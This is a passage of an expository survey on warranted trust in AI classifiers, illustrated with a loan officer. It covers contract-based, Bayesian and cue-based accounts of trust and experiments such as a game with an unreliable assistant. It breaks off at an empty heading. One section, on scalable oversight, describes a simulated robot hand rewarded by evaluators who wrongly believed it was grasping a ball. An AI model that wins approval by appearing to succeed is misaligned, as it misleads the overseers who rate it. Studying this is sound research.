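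The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. An officer might first estimate that the classifier is right on 90% of salaried applicants. The researchers then replace it with a version that is right on 60%, which the officer uses for a month. If the officer's estimate falls to 65%, the trust mostly depended on performance. If the estimate stays at 90%, the trust probably depended on something else.

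The officer's estimate may also stay the same because the officer had no way to notice the change. Loans take months or years to fail, so a month of work may reveal little about accuracy even to an attentive officer. The experiment therefore needs to give participants evidence of the change. It also needs a comparison group whose classifier stays the same, to separate the effect of the change from the effects of time and practice.

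Jacovi and colleagues propose the protocol but do not try it, and they call methods for evaluating warrant underdeveloped. They cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues that found even data scientists are susceptible to unwarranted trust. They also warn against a common substitute, testing whether users can predict a model's outputs. Users may predict well for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, and a test on single cases cannot assess contracts about privacy or the overall pattern of answers.

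It is also hard to find tasks that carry a real risk and on which users depend on the model. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven text datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust, judging roughly by how long the texts take to read and whether a mistake would matter.

A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust, but researchers often ask participants to rate their trust in a model and count an increase as a success. Miller describes designs that other researchers have used to test explanations while also varying the model's trustworthiness. In one, participants become familiar with two models, one of which the researchers have made worse, perhaps by adding random noise. The participants then choose which model will handle each new task, without seeing its answer. If an explanation works, they will choose the better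 model more often. In another design, participants are shown one model and choose between relying on it and doing the task themselves.

Participants' choices between models measure reliance, and Miller recommends combining this measure with questionnaires and interviews. Payoff-based measures instead compare people's choices with the best possible ones. Observing which model people choose is more practical than a before-and-after rating, but it cannot show why they chose it. A participant who picks the better model may have understood the explanation or only noticed that the model made fewer mistakes.

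### What "perceives" leaves out

In this account, trust requires H to perceive that M is trustworthy to C, but the definition does not describe this perception further. Two officers may both believe that the classifier is right on at least 90% of salaried applicants. One thinks the figure is 91% but is unsure, while the other is certain it is 99%. By the definition, both trust the classifier to the same contract, though a few bad loans might change the first officer's mind and not the second's.

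The definition also gives no way to work out what an officer expects in an unfamiliar case. For example, the officer may or may not think the contract covers an applicant with a salary and a small side business. Researchers would need a fuller description of the officer's mental model to predict what the officer will do. Miller acknowledges that trust is a sliding scale, "perhaps better represented by a probability or confidence", and one later proposal treats it as a probability over what the classifier might be.

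This gap also affects the protocol, because the first and third steps measure a level of trust and the definition has no levels. Researchers have to choose their own scale, and two scales might give different results for how much trust was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues mention other limits of their account. It begins from a definition of trust between people that many sociologists consider too simple. It mainly concerns individual users, not organisations. It treats each interaction as a clean slate, so it omits personality, culture, earlier trust or distrust, and the recovery of trust after a failure. It also excludes trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer. They regard this as trust between people, to which their causal test does not apply. This is a large omission for a bank that buys a classifier because of the seller's reputation.

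### Can people trust a machine?

Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on machines, meaning that they can depend on them but not trust them. Durán and Pozzi describe trust between people as this reliance plus an extra factor, and explain why the usual candidates for that factor are problematic when applied to AI.

On affective accounts, trust differs from reliance because it involves good will. We trust a friend with a secret because the friend cares about us. On normative accounts, the difference is obligation. We think the friend ought to keep the secret and would blame them for telling it. Neither account fits a classifier, which cares about nobody and is not a fit target for blame. On rational-choice accounts, to trust someone is to judge that they will probably do what we expect. This could apply to a classifier, but critics reply that it describes only reliance, because it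 does not explain why people feel betrayed by a friend but merely disappointed by a car that won't start.

Some of these philosophers also think that talk of trusting AI is harmful. Joanna Bryson argues that it lets developers and companies shift the blame for failures onto their software. Mark Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Tallant, whose work on contractual trust Jacovi and colleagues build on, later dismissed efforts to promote trust in automated cars as marketing.

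Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI, even though it has none, and may feel betrayed when it fails. They therefore limit their definition of trust to systems that the user sees as having intentions, and call the attitude to any other machine reliance. Work by Landes, Claessens and Everett gives some support for the claim about people. Participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI system, but not the moon or a number. However, the moon and numbers don't perform tasks for anyone, so a comparison with a ladder or a bridge would be a better test of whether people mean more than reliance.

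The reply makes trust depend on whether a person attributes intent to the classifier. Imagine two loan officers who have the same beliefs about when the classifier is right and the same amount to lose. One thinks of it as a colleague with opinions, and the other as a formula. By Jacovi and colleagues' account, only the first can trust it, although the contract, the risk and the test of warrant would apply equally well to both. Attributing intent may answer the philosophers, but the rest of the definition does not depend on it.

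Durán and Pozzi discuss four other replies, each of which has its own difficulty.

| Reply | Main idea | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | AI has a minimal kind of agency, through its role in a social setting | Minimal agency may not be enough for responsibility |
| Ferrario and colleagues | To trust a system is to rely on it without continuing to monitor it | People can also stop monitoring things that they merely rely on |
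| Nickel | To trust a system is to give it some authority to decide, and its makers are obliged to ensure that it works | This may be only trust in the makers |
| Sutrop | People trust the developers, and only rely on the system | Developers cannot always foresee what a system will learn to do |

Nickel's view is closest to the idea of a contract, because it lets users have expectations of a classifier while its makers carry the obligation. It also keeps what is right in Bryson's warning, since the bank can hold the developer to account if the classifier breaks its contract.

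The dispute matters more for assigning blame than for measurement. Researchers could replace "trust" with "reliance" throughout and still ask what the officer expects, what is at stake and whether the classifier's performance caused the expectation. Some researchers already mix the terms. For example, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, places Jacovi and colleagues' warranted trust under the heading of justified reliance.

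### When the contract is the wrong one

More recently, Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust, and that this gets in the way of people and AI systems adjusting to each other as they make decisions together. Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but that is not enough to determine whether the hiker made a good decision.

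Benk and Sokol say that the hiker faced decisions at three levels. The first is which path to take. The second is how to choose, for instance by following the tool, asking an experienced hiker or waiting for the fog to clear. The third is what the decision is about, including the goals and the available options. Following an AI recommendation means delegating the choice, which is only one strategy at the second level. Researchers who study trust ask whether the tool deserves this delegation, and usually treat the rest of the problem as settled.

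Benk and Sokol think this is reasonable in a "small world", where the possible states and outcomes are known, and a mistake in a "large world", where some of them are unknown or unknowable. They argue that calibrating trust depends on three conditions that large worlds often don't meet. Someone must be able to tell whether the AI's output was correct. The standard for judging it must stay the same, but an AI system may change what its user wants. The goals and options must be fixed in advance. They believe that many experiments meet these conditions only by turning a large-world problem into a small one.

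The paper argues that researchers use trust beyond its proper scope, not that trust is irrelevant. It also concedes that it is hard to judge a decision by its process alone, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to show that people decide better when a system helps them with goals and strategies. The paper also does not count the studies that make the mistake it describes.

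Jacovi and colleagues' framework can describe the hiker's case. The tool fulfilled a contract about distance, but the hiker needed one about safety. This mismatch supports their recommendation to make contracts explicit. It also supports Benk and Sokol's point, because testing whether trust is warranted cannot show which contract a person ought to want.

Classifiers are closer to a small world than most AI systems, since they have fixed categories and developers can often check their answers. The bank will eventually learn whether the people it lent to repaid. But an officer could also offer an applicant a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or wait for another year's accounts. A classifier that predicts only repayment or default does not compare these options, however accurate it is.

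## Trust as a probability over what the classifier might be

The contract account leaves open how strongly a user believes a classifier will keep its contract, and what would change that belief. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) answer both questions with probabilities in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*. They assume the user has several descriptions of the system in mind, any of which might be true. Trust then depends on how likely the system is to keep the contract, averaged over those descriptions.

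### Three kinds of model

Zahedi and colleagues wrote their framework for planning agents, such as robots that choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. By a "model" they mean any formal description of a task's goals, the state of the world and the effects of actions. The framework has three parts:

- **M_R** is the system's own model, which determines what it does.
- **𝕄** is the set of models that the user thinks the system might have, each with a probability.
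- **M\*** is the user's model of the task, which describes the ideal way to do it.

M\* may come from the user's own skill, from watching experienced people or from an employer's expectations. The user forms the contract by deciding how close the system has to come to this ideal.

A credit classifier makes no plans, so the loan officer's case below is an illustration, not something Zahedi and colleagues tested. M_R is the classifier's actual accuracy on each kind of applicant, and 𝕄 contains the officer's guesses about that accuracy. M\* is the officer's idea of a good lending decision. The contract is that the classifier's answer on the next applicant will be right.

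### The believed chance that the contract will hold

The user's believed chance that the system will keep the contract C is

P(C_H) = Σ P(C_H | M) × P(M)

where the sum runs over every model M in 𝕄. P(M) is the probability the user gives to M, and P(C_H | M) is the chance of success if M is true. For a robot, Zahedi and colleagues suggest calculating P(C_H | M) from the cost of the cheapest plan available under M. For a classifier, it is just the accuracy that M describes. Trust is an increasing function of P(C_H), so a higher probability always means more trust.

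Suppose the officer gives a probability of 0.7 to "right 95% of the time on everyone" and 0.3 to "right 50% of the time on the self-employed". The believed chance of a right answer on a self-employed applicant is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

When the officer learns whether an answer was right, Bayes's rule gives the new probabilities. The officer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the candidate would produce that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one error, the products are 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the first candidate and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the second, so the first candidate's probability falls to 0.035/0.185, or about 0.19.

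| Outcomes seen on self-employed applicants | Probability of "95% on everyone" | Believed chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.815 |
| One right answer | 0.82 | 0.867 |
| One error | 0.19 | 0.585 |
| Two errors | 0.02 | 0.510 |

The classifier's true accuracy on these applicants is 0.5, so the second candidate is correct. An error is ten times as likely under the second candidate as under the first, so errors quickly move the officer's belief toward the second. A right answer is only 1.9 times as likely under the first, so it moves belief less, and toward the wrong candidate. The first answer the officer sees has an even chance of being misleading.

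Explanations can also change the probabilities. An officer who learned that the training data contained very few self-employed people could assign a higher probability to the second candidate before seeing any errors.

### Appropriate trust and the decision to rely

Zahedi and colleagues define trust as appropriate when the believed chance equals the actual chance:

P(C_H) = P(C_R | M_R)

The right-hand side is the probability that the system actually keeps the contract. The officer's trust is 0.315 too high at first and about 0.01 too high after two errors. Under a strict reading, the definition would still count trust that is 0.01 too high as inappropriate, so anyone applying the definition needs to choose a margin of tolerance.

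Trust can also meet this definition by accident. Another officer might think the classifier is either right on every self-employed applicant or wrong on every one, with equal probability. This officer also expects an accuracy of 0.5, which is correct, although both possibilities are false. A single outcome would move that expectation to 1 or 0, whereas an officer who was sure the accuracy was 0.5 would not change their expectation. Predicting how trust will respond to new evidence therefore requires the full set of probabilities, not just their average.

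To get from trust to reliance, Zahedi and colleagues use expected value. Accepting the system's answer is worth

P(C_H) × (gain if right) − (1 − P(C_H)) × (loss if wrong)

and the user accepts if this exceeds the value of turning the answer down, which is a fixed cost. Suppose a right answer gains the bank 1, a wrong one loses it 4, and passing the applicant to a senior colleague costs 0.5. The officer should then accept the answer whenever P(C_H) is above 0.7. At 0.815 the officer follows the classifier, and after one error, at 0.585, the officer doesn't. On a bigger loan, where a wrong answer loses 9, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the officer would pass the applicant on from the start, despite trusting the classifier just as much.

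### Tests with videos of robots

Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework on 123 people recruited online, who imagined that they were advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Participants read about a task and the robots they might encounter, and answered a 15-item trust questionnaire. They then watched a video of the robot at work and answered the questionnaire again. The researchers split them into six groups of 18 to 22, one for each combination of three tasks and a favourable or unfavourable video. The tasks matched Lee and See's three kinds of information:

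- **Performance:** The robot had to move a heavy block, and participants read that it was equally likely to be able or unable to lift it. In the video it either succeeded or failed.
- **Process:** The robot had to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. It either took one within easy reach or moved some red blocks to get at one underneath.
- **Purpose:** The robot was equally likely to share or not share the participant's goal, which was for a friend to win a block-stacking contest. It helped either the friend or the friend's rival.

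The table gives the change in total trust as Cohen's d, which is the change divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | After the favourable video | After the unfavourable video |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | +1.14 | −1.47 |
| Process | +0.97 | +0.65 |
| Purpose | +0.66 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| All three together | +0.92 | −0.29 (p = 0.05) |

Favourable videos raised trust in all three tasks. Unfavourable videos clearly lowered it only in the task where the robot failed to lift the block. In the process task, trust rose even after the unfavourable video, probably because the robot still got a block into the bowl. Zahedi and colleagues argue that this fits the framework, because the video made participants more certain that the robot was capable while also showing that it worked in a roundabout way.

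That may be right, but the researchers never asked participants how probable they thought each kind of robot was, so they could not check it. The experiment tested whether trust moved in the predicted direction, not whether the formula gives the right amount. Most theories of trust would also predict that people trust a robot less after seeing it fail.

The experiment gave only partial support for separating the three kinds of information. As expected, the performance videos changed participants' performance ratings the most. But the favourable process and purpose videos raised performance ratings more than the ratings they were meant to affect. The questionnaire's wording may partly explain this, because its items about purpose measure whether participants have faith that the robot will complete its task, not whether they think it is on their side.

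### When the true description is missing

Bayes's rule moves probability only among candidates the user already has in mind. Zahedi and colleagues assume that at least some of these can produce solutions comparable to the user's ideal, so that trust can rise, but they don't assume that the user has thought of the particular way the system fails.

Suppose the officer considers only two possibilities, that the classifier is right 95% of the time for every kind of applicant or that it is right 80% of the time for every kind. The bank's classifier is actually right on 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of the self-employed, or 80% overall. After enough cases, the officer will be almost certain that it is right 80% of the time for every kind of applicant. This level of trust is appropriate for an applicant chosen at random, but it is 30 points too high for the self-employed and 15 points too low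 for the salaried. More cases won't correct the error, because under both possibilities the classifier is equally accurate for the two groups.

A researcher who lists the candidates on the officer's behalf can make the same mistake. If the officer suspects that the classifier fails on young applicants, but the researcher's list has nothing about age, the probabilities the researcher infers will describe beliefs the officer doesn't hold. Experiments on how people learn a classifier's errors can test whether they think of the relevant groups.

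### Two users with the same evidence

In Zahedi and colleagues' framework, two users who have seen the same results can differ in trust because they started with different probabilities. *Prior to Trust* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero) describes a different source of disagreement. In its example, a classifier that identifies wolves has done well in tests. It then labels two new photographs as wolves, one of which shows a Siberian husky. A user who knows little about dogs accepts both labels, while a dog trainer rejects the label on the husky.

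Petrolo and colleagues explain this with two notions of trust:

- **Trust₁:** The user has evidence that the system's output accords with the behaviour the user expects of it.
- **Trust₂:** The user trusts₁ the system, and its output is compatible with the beliefs the user held before using it.

Both users trust₁ the classifier, since one mistake hardly affects its test record, but only the first user trusts₂ it on the husky. Petrolo and colleagues compare trust₁ to frequentist statistics, which would check the share of right answers over many trials against the expected share. They compare trust₂ to Bayesian statistics, in which prior beliefs also affect the conclusion.

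The two users may agree completely about the classifier, but they know different things about the photograph. Similarly, a loan officer who has heard that an applicant's employer closed last week may reject an answer from a classifier they rate very highly. To predict whether a user will rely on a classifier in a particular case, researchers therefore need to know what the user believes about the case as well as about the classifier.

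Trust₂ is harder to apply when the user is unsure, because the definition does not specify how much disagreement makes an output incompatible with prior beliefs. If any disagreement made an output incompatible, nobody could trust a classifier that corrected them. Bayes's rule instead adjusts the user's belief by degrees. Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and a classifier that is right on 95% of both repayers and defaulters predicts repayment. The officer should raise that chance to about 93%. If the wolf classifier were equally accurate, a trainer who gave the husky a 0.1% chance of being a wolf should raise that to about 2%, and still reject the answer. Petrolo and colleagues leave a formal framework for their two notions to future work.

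### How cues become perceptions

A user can update their beliefs correctly only if they notice the evidence and understand it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues examine this step in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* using their trustworthiness assessment model, which they adapt from psychological accounts of how people judge each other. People can't see directly how extraverted someone is, so they guess from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Users similarly judge a system's trustworthiness from its test results, answers and interface, the maker's brand or a colleague's opinion.

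The judgement is accurate only if four conditions hold. The last column gives examples from the bank.

| Condition | What it requires | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue really does indicate trustworthiness | The officer goes by the seller's reputation |
| Availability | The user can get the cue | The seller publishes only the overall accuracy |
| Detection | The user notices the cue | The accuracy for each group is behind a small link |
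| Utilisation | The user interprets and weighs the cue properly | The officer reads "50% accurate on the self-employed" as "half of them default" |

Schlicker and colleagues treat a system's actual trustworthiness as relative to the user's standards, which work much like a contract. In medical diagnosis, for instance, a novice might be right to trust a system that is 85% accurate, while an expert who is already more accurate than that without help might require 95%.

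The user's perception has three parts: the standards the system seems to meet, those it seems to fail, and those the user is unsure about. The user is willing to trust the system if the first part is large enough. Keeping uncertainty separate distinguishes an officer who knows the classifier is right half the time from one who has no idea how often it is right, although both might give 0.5 as their estimate. Schlicker and colleagues give no formula for how users combine cues and leave that to experiments, so their theory can explain why a judgement went wrong but can't predict how much a user will trust the system.

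The theory also separates accurate judgements from justified ones. If the seller reports only that the classifier is right on 80% of applicants, an officer with no other information may reasonably expect 80% accuracy on the self-employed. The available cues justify this judgement, but it is wrong by 30 points. Schlicker and colleagues warn that the term "calibrated trust" can hide this distinction and lead people to blame the user for a missing cue. Here the seller should publish the accuracy for each group, and training the officer would do little good.

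Many cues come from other people. A developer tests a system, a certifier relies partly on the developer's figures, a manager relies on the certificate, and the user hears from the manager. Each judges by their own standards, which the next person may not share. A certifier might approve the credit classifier for its overall accuracy, and the officer might assume that the certificate covers every group. The officer could also count the same evidence several times. If three colleagues praise the classifier because they all read the seller's brochure, their opinions amount to one piece of evidence.

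### Are users Bayesian?

Zahedi and colleagues model users as people who update by Bayes's rule. Some of the evidence that Schlicker and colleagues collect suggests otherwise, including a finding that errors reduce trust more when they come early in a person's experience of a system. Under Bayes's rule, one error and two right answers on self-employed applicants should leave the believed chance at about 0.71 for the officer with two candidates, whichever came first.

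Lay people also seem to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large tests. Suppose a test found that the classifier was right on 500 of 1,000 self-employed applicants, and the officer then saw it get ten in a row right. It would have been right on 50.5% of all these cases. An officer who now expected 80% would be giving the last ten far too much weight, unless there was reason to think that the branch's applicants differed from those in the test.

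These findings count against Bayes's rule as a description of how users revise their beliefs. The rule is still useful as a standard, since it gives the belief a user should have reached from the evidence they saw. Researchers could use it to tell whether an officer's trust is wrong because the evidence was misleading or because the officer misread it.

### What a person's ratings reveal

Knowing what people believe about a system also helps to interpret their judgements of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how to do this for systems that learn from human ratings. It mentions an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their good ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known what the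 evaluators believed, they could have treated those ratings as approval of grasping.

Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features. The evaluator gives every feature a value, which may be negative. Then

true worth = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (its value)

rating = Σ (strength the evaluator believes it has) × (its value)

where both sums run over all the features. If the developers know the actual and believed strengths, they can try to work out the values from the ratings.

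One of Lang and Forré's examples is about an evaluator of computer code who cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. To illustrate with invented numbers, the evaluator values validity at 2 and a vulnerability at −5, but misses the vulnerability in a valid piece of code and rates the code 2. Developers who assume that the evaluator saw the vulnerability, and who already know the value of validity, will conclude that vulnerabilities are worth 0. Developers who know that the evaluator missed it will realise that this rating contains no information about vulnerabilities. If the evaluator then spots a vulnerability in another valid piece of code and rates that code −3, these developers can work out the correct value despite the earlier mistake, because −3 − 2 = −5.

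Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that remains after all the ratings have been collected. They prove that it disappears if the features the evaluator believes are present in the rated examples are varied enough that scaling and adding them can reproduce the actual features of any possible behaviour. So in practice, the evaluator can miss some problems but must notice each kind at least sometimes.

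Developers rarely know exactly what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré prove that developers can instead use a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true worth and ratings that the evaluator's real beliefs allow. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the correct values. But it may leave more ambiguity than the true model, so developers may need more varied examples.

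To build such a model, Lang and Forré suggest taking a large AI model's internal features and prompting a copy of the model to think like a typical human evaluator. An alternative is to use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might have the same blind spots as a person. They have not tested these ideas and call this part of their proposal speculative. It is unclear, for example, whether prompting a model to imitate a person also changes its internal features to match. The theorems also assume that the evaluator's values add up across features and, in the main version, that the evaluator can state them as exact ratings.

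### Recovering beliefs from behaviour

The same difficulty arises when researchers try to infer trust from reliance, because a single decision not to rely on the classifier could reflect either low trust or high stakes. Suppose an officer passes a self-employed applicant to a colleague despite the classifier's approval. The officer may believe that the classifier has a 58.5% chance of being right and that a mistake would lose 4. An officer who believed that the chance was 81.5% and that a mistake would lose 9 would do the same.

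Researchers can learn more about an officer's estimate by setting the payoffs themselves. An officer who follows the classifier when the threshold is 0.7, but not when it is 0.85, presumably puts the chance that it is right somewhere in between. These choices still don't reveal the candidates behind the estimate. An officer who gives two candidates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an officer who is certain that the classifier's accuracy is 81.5% will make the same choices until they see whether an answer was right. Only the first will then revise their estimate.

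Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of four doctors and a classifier that detects COVID-19 from blood tests and gives its rules as explanations. The doctors diagnosed four patients, first alone and then with the classifier, which was right about two of the patients. They then rated seven qualities of the rules, such as accuracy and completeness, and stated how strongly each quality affected the others and their trust. The researchers put these answers into a network called a fuzzy cognitive map and ran it until the values settled. On a scale from −1 (distrust) to 1 (trust), the doctors scored 0.81, −0.76, 1.00 and 0.

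The scores roughly matched how the doctors had used the classifier, but four people are too few to validate the method. The last doctor scored 0 because they reported that none of the qualities affected their trust. The maps show what makes a doctor trust the classifier but not when the doctor expects it to be right, so they can't predict for which patients the doctor would follow it. A more useful question for the loan officer might be how many of the classifier's next ten answers on self-employed applicants will be right.

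Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to estimate trust continuously while people used a system. Fifteen participants worked with a chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each of the 144 recorded steps, the software estimated the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The trust estimate depended mostly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's answer, with a weight of 84.5%, and otherwise on the user's ratings. The trustworthiness estimate changed when a human observer recorded a flaw or an improvement. If the two estimates differed by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software reported over-trust or under-trust and displayed a warning or encouragement.

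The observers deliberately added flaws to some answers. In 16 of 25 cases where the chatbot's estimate fell, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. Participants may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and accepted the answers anyway, in which case the trust estimate would barely reflect their doubts.

The gap between the two numbers is also hard to interpret. The chatbot's estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge, so the software classed every participant as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered anything. One participant on the legal tasks started with a trust estimate of 0.658, which might have been appropriate for legal work. Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of apparent over-trust. But corrections raise the chatbot's estimate by design, so the gap could narrow without any change in what the user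 believed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the sizes of these adjustments by judgement rather than from data, and conclude that future versions should start from evidence about the specific task.

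## How people learn where a classifier errs

A user who revises beliefs by Bayes's rule can only discover weaknesses they have already thought of. Bansal and colleagues designed a simple game to study whether people think of the right ones.

### A game with an unreliable assistant

Players work on an imaginary assembly line and decide whether each passing object is defective. The objects differ in features such as colour, shape and size. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. Players can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer. They then receive feedback and a payment.

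| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs imitate high-stakes work, where the loss from a mistake is much larger than the gain from a right answer. By the same expected-value rule as for the loan officer, a player should accept only if they think Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

Players can't learn to spot defects themselves, because the rule for what counts as defective is random. To earn a high score, they have to learn when Marvin fails.

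For each version of the game, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed workers who tried but failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well people do.

### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Marvin's errors depend on a hidden condition, such as "small and circular". Each requirement in the condition is a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction. A longer condition may link several conjunctions with "or". The researchers varied three properties:

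- **Parsimony** is the simplicity of the error boundary. "Red and square" is more parsimonious than "red and square, or small and circular".
- **Stochasticity** is the randomness that remains once the condition is known. If Marvin is wrong on every small circle and right on everything else, the boundary is non-stochastic.
- **Dimensionality** is the number of features that describe each object. If every feature has two values, there are 12 possible conditions with two literals when objects have three features, and 40 when they have five.

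The bank's classifier has a parsimonious error boundary, because a single literal ("self-employed") identifies the group on which it errs most. But the boundary is also stochastic, because the classifier is wrong on 50% of the self-employed and 5% of everyone else.

Errors can look random for several reasons. The outcome may be partly unpredictable, the classifier may get some unusual cases wrong because it uses a simple general rule, or the user may be unable to see the feature that matters. If the classifier failed only on self-employed people with new bank accounts, and the officer's screen didn't show the age of the account, its errors would seem random to the officer.

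### Inferring beliefs from accept and override choices

Bansal and colleagues inferred what workers believed from the objects on which they accepted or overrode Marvin's advice. They describe one worker in detail, who played a version with three features where Marvin was wrong on all small circles:

1. The worker accepted bad advice on a small red circle, lost money, and began to override Marvin on small red circles.
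2. The worker went on accepting its advice on small blue circles and lost money several more times before overriding it on those as well.
3. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the worker overrode Marvin on every small circle and made no further errors.

Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. The worker's early mental model was over-fitted: it was too narrow and missed some of Marvin's errors. An over-generalised model is too broad, as when a player distrusts Marvin on all small objects. A player who is unsure should prefer to over-generalise, because a missed error costs 16 cents, while an unnecessary override forgoes only 4.

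This reading of the worker's choices is plausible, but other beliefs could produce the same choices. The worker may have thought that colour mattered, or may not have thought about blue circles at all.

The researchers measured learning by comparing all workers' earnings in each round with those of an ideal player who knew the error boundary. The average gap shrank as the game went on, which showed that workers were learning when to override Marvin.

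### Which error patterns people learned

Workers scored lower when the error condition had two conjunctions instead of one. The researchers gave different workers equivalent conditions built from different features, such as "red and square" or "blue and circular", so that one eye-catching feature would not distort the comparison. Scores also generally fell as the number of features increased.

Adding literals to a single conjunction raised scores. Bansal and colleagues explain that the extra literals make the errors more specific, since "small, red and circular" covers fewer kinds of object than "small". But the extra literals also make the boundary less parsimonious by their own definition, which counts literals as well as conjunctions. Adding a second conjunction also lengthens the rule, but it extends the rule to more kinds of object, so the range of objects may matter more than the length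 of the rule.

The researchers tested stochasticity by varying how often Marvin was wrong on objects that met the condition and on objects that didn't. The table adds the average payoff from accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the error rates.

| Error rate if condition met | Error rate if not met | Payoff from accepting if met | Payoff from accepting if not met | Share of workers choosing the best action |
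|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Workers could cope with some randomness in Marvin's errors as long as Marvin was always right outside the condition. When Marvin also made errors outside it, the workers hardly improved. The researchers conclude that such a boundary is hard to learn.

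Another possible reason is risk aversion. In the last version, even a worker who knew the condition perfectly would gain only 1 cent on average by accepting advice on the other objects, and would risk losing 16. Someone who disliked risk might press "compute" every time, even after learning the pattern. The experiment therefore can't fully separate workers who failed to learn the pattern from those who learned it but were reluctant to act on it.

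Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider how easily people can learn a classifier's errors, even if this makes the classifier slightly less accurate. Suppose the bank could replace its classifier, which is right on 80% of applicants, with one that is right on 85% but makes its errors at random. An officer who is right 70% of the time should always follow the new classifier, and would get 85% of cases right. The same officer would get 86.7% right with the old classifier by following it only on salaried applicants. The old classifier is therefore better for this officer, but an officer who never learns the pattern and always follows the old classifier would get only 80% right.

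They also suggest leaving out features that add little accuracy, and keeping updates compatible with what users have already learned.

### What the game leaves out

Because the task was artificial, the researchers could set the error pattern exactly, and differences in expertise could not affect the scores. The task is therefore a good test of whether people can learn an error boundary from experience, but the scores do not reliably predict how well people would learn one at work.

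A loan officer can read an application and notice something wrong with the classifier's answer, but the game's players know nothing about defects. Their "compute" button is free and always right, whereas the officer's own judgement is wrong 30% of the time. The game therefore can't show whether a fallible person and a fallible classifier would do better together than either alone. Players also get feedback after every choice, while the officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

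The error conditions are arbitrary too, so players have little reason to expect Marvin to fail on one kind of object and not another. In real use, people have ideas about which cases are difficult and which resemble each other. The game doesn't show whether those ideas help.

*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper from July 2026, notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI error. But several studies have examined what people expect from an AI system after seeing some of its answers.

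### From answers seen to answers expected

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked how people generalise from one answer to another. They studied language models, which handle so many kinds of question that users can try only a few before deciding what to use them for. They define the human generalisation function as

b(x | x′, f)

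which is the user's believed chance that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to question x′.

Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, in subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 examples.

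In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy should not affect what people expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used its predictions to select more of those pairs for the survey.

They then used 492 new pairs to test how well different methods could predict whether people's beliefs would change. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

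| Information or method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer people saw was correct | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |
| BERT, trained on the survey and reading both questions | 0.81 |

People thus generalise in regular patterns that depend on the subject of the questions. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% of the time versus 32%). For example, it predicted that seeing a model fail a basic question about colour would affect how people expected it to do on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it succeed would not.

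These patterns can mislead people. Participants who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about football players swapping positions became more confident that a model would solve an almost identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, solved the first and failed the second. An ordinary user would not notice a difference between the two puzzles, so the model's errors would look random, much like those in the hardest version of the Marvin game.

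### When a better model gives worse results

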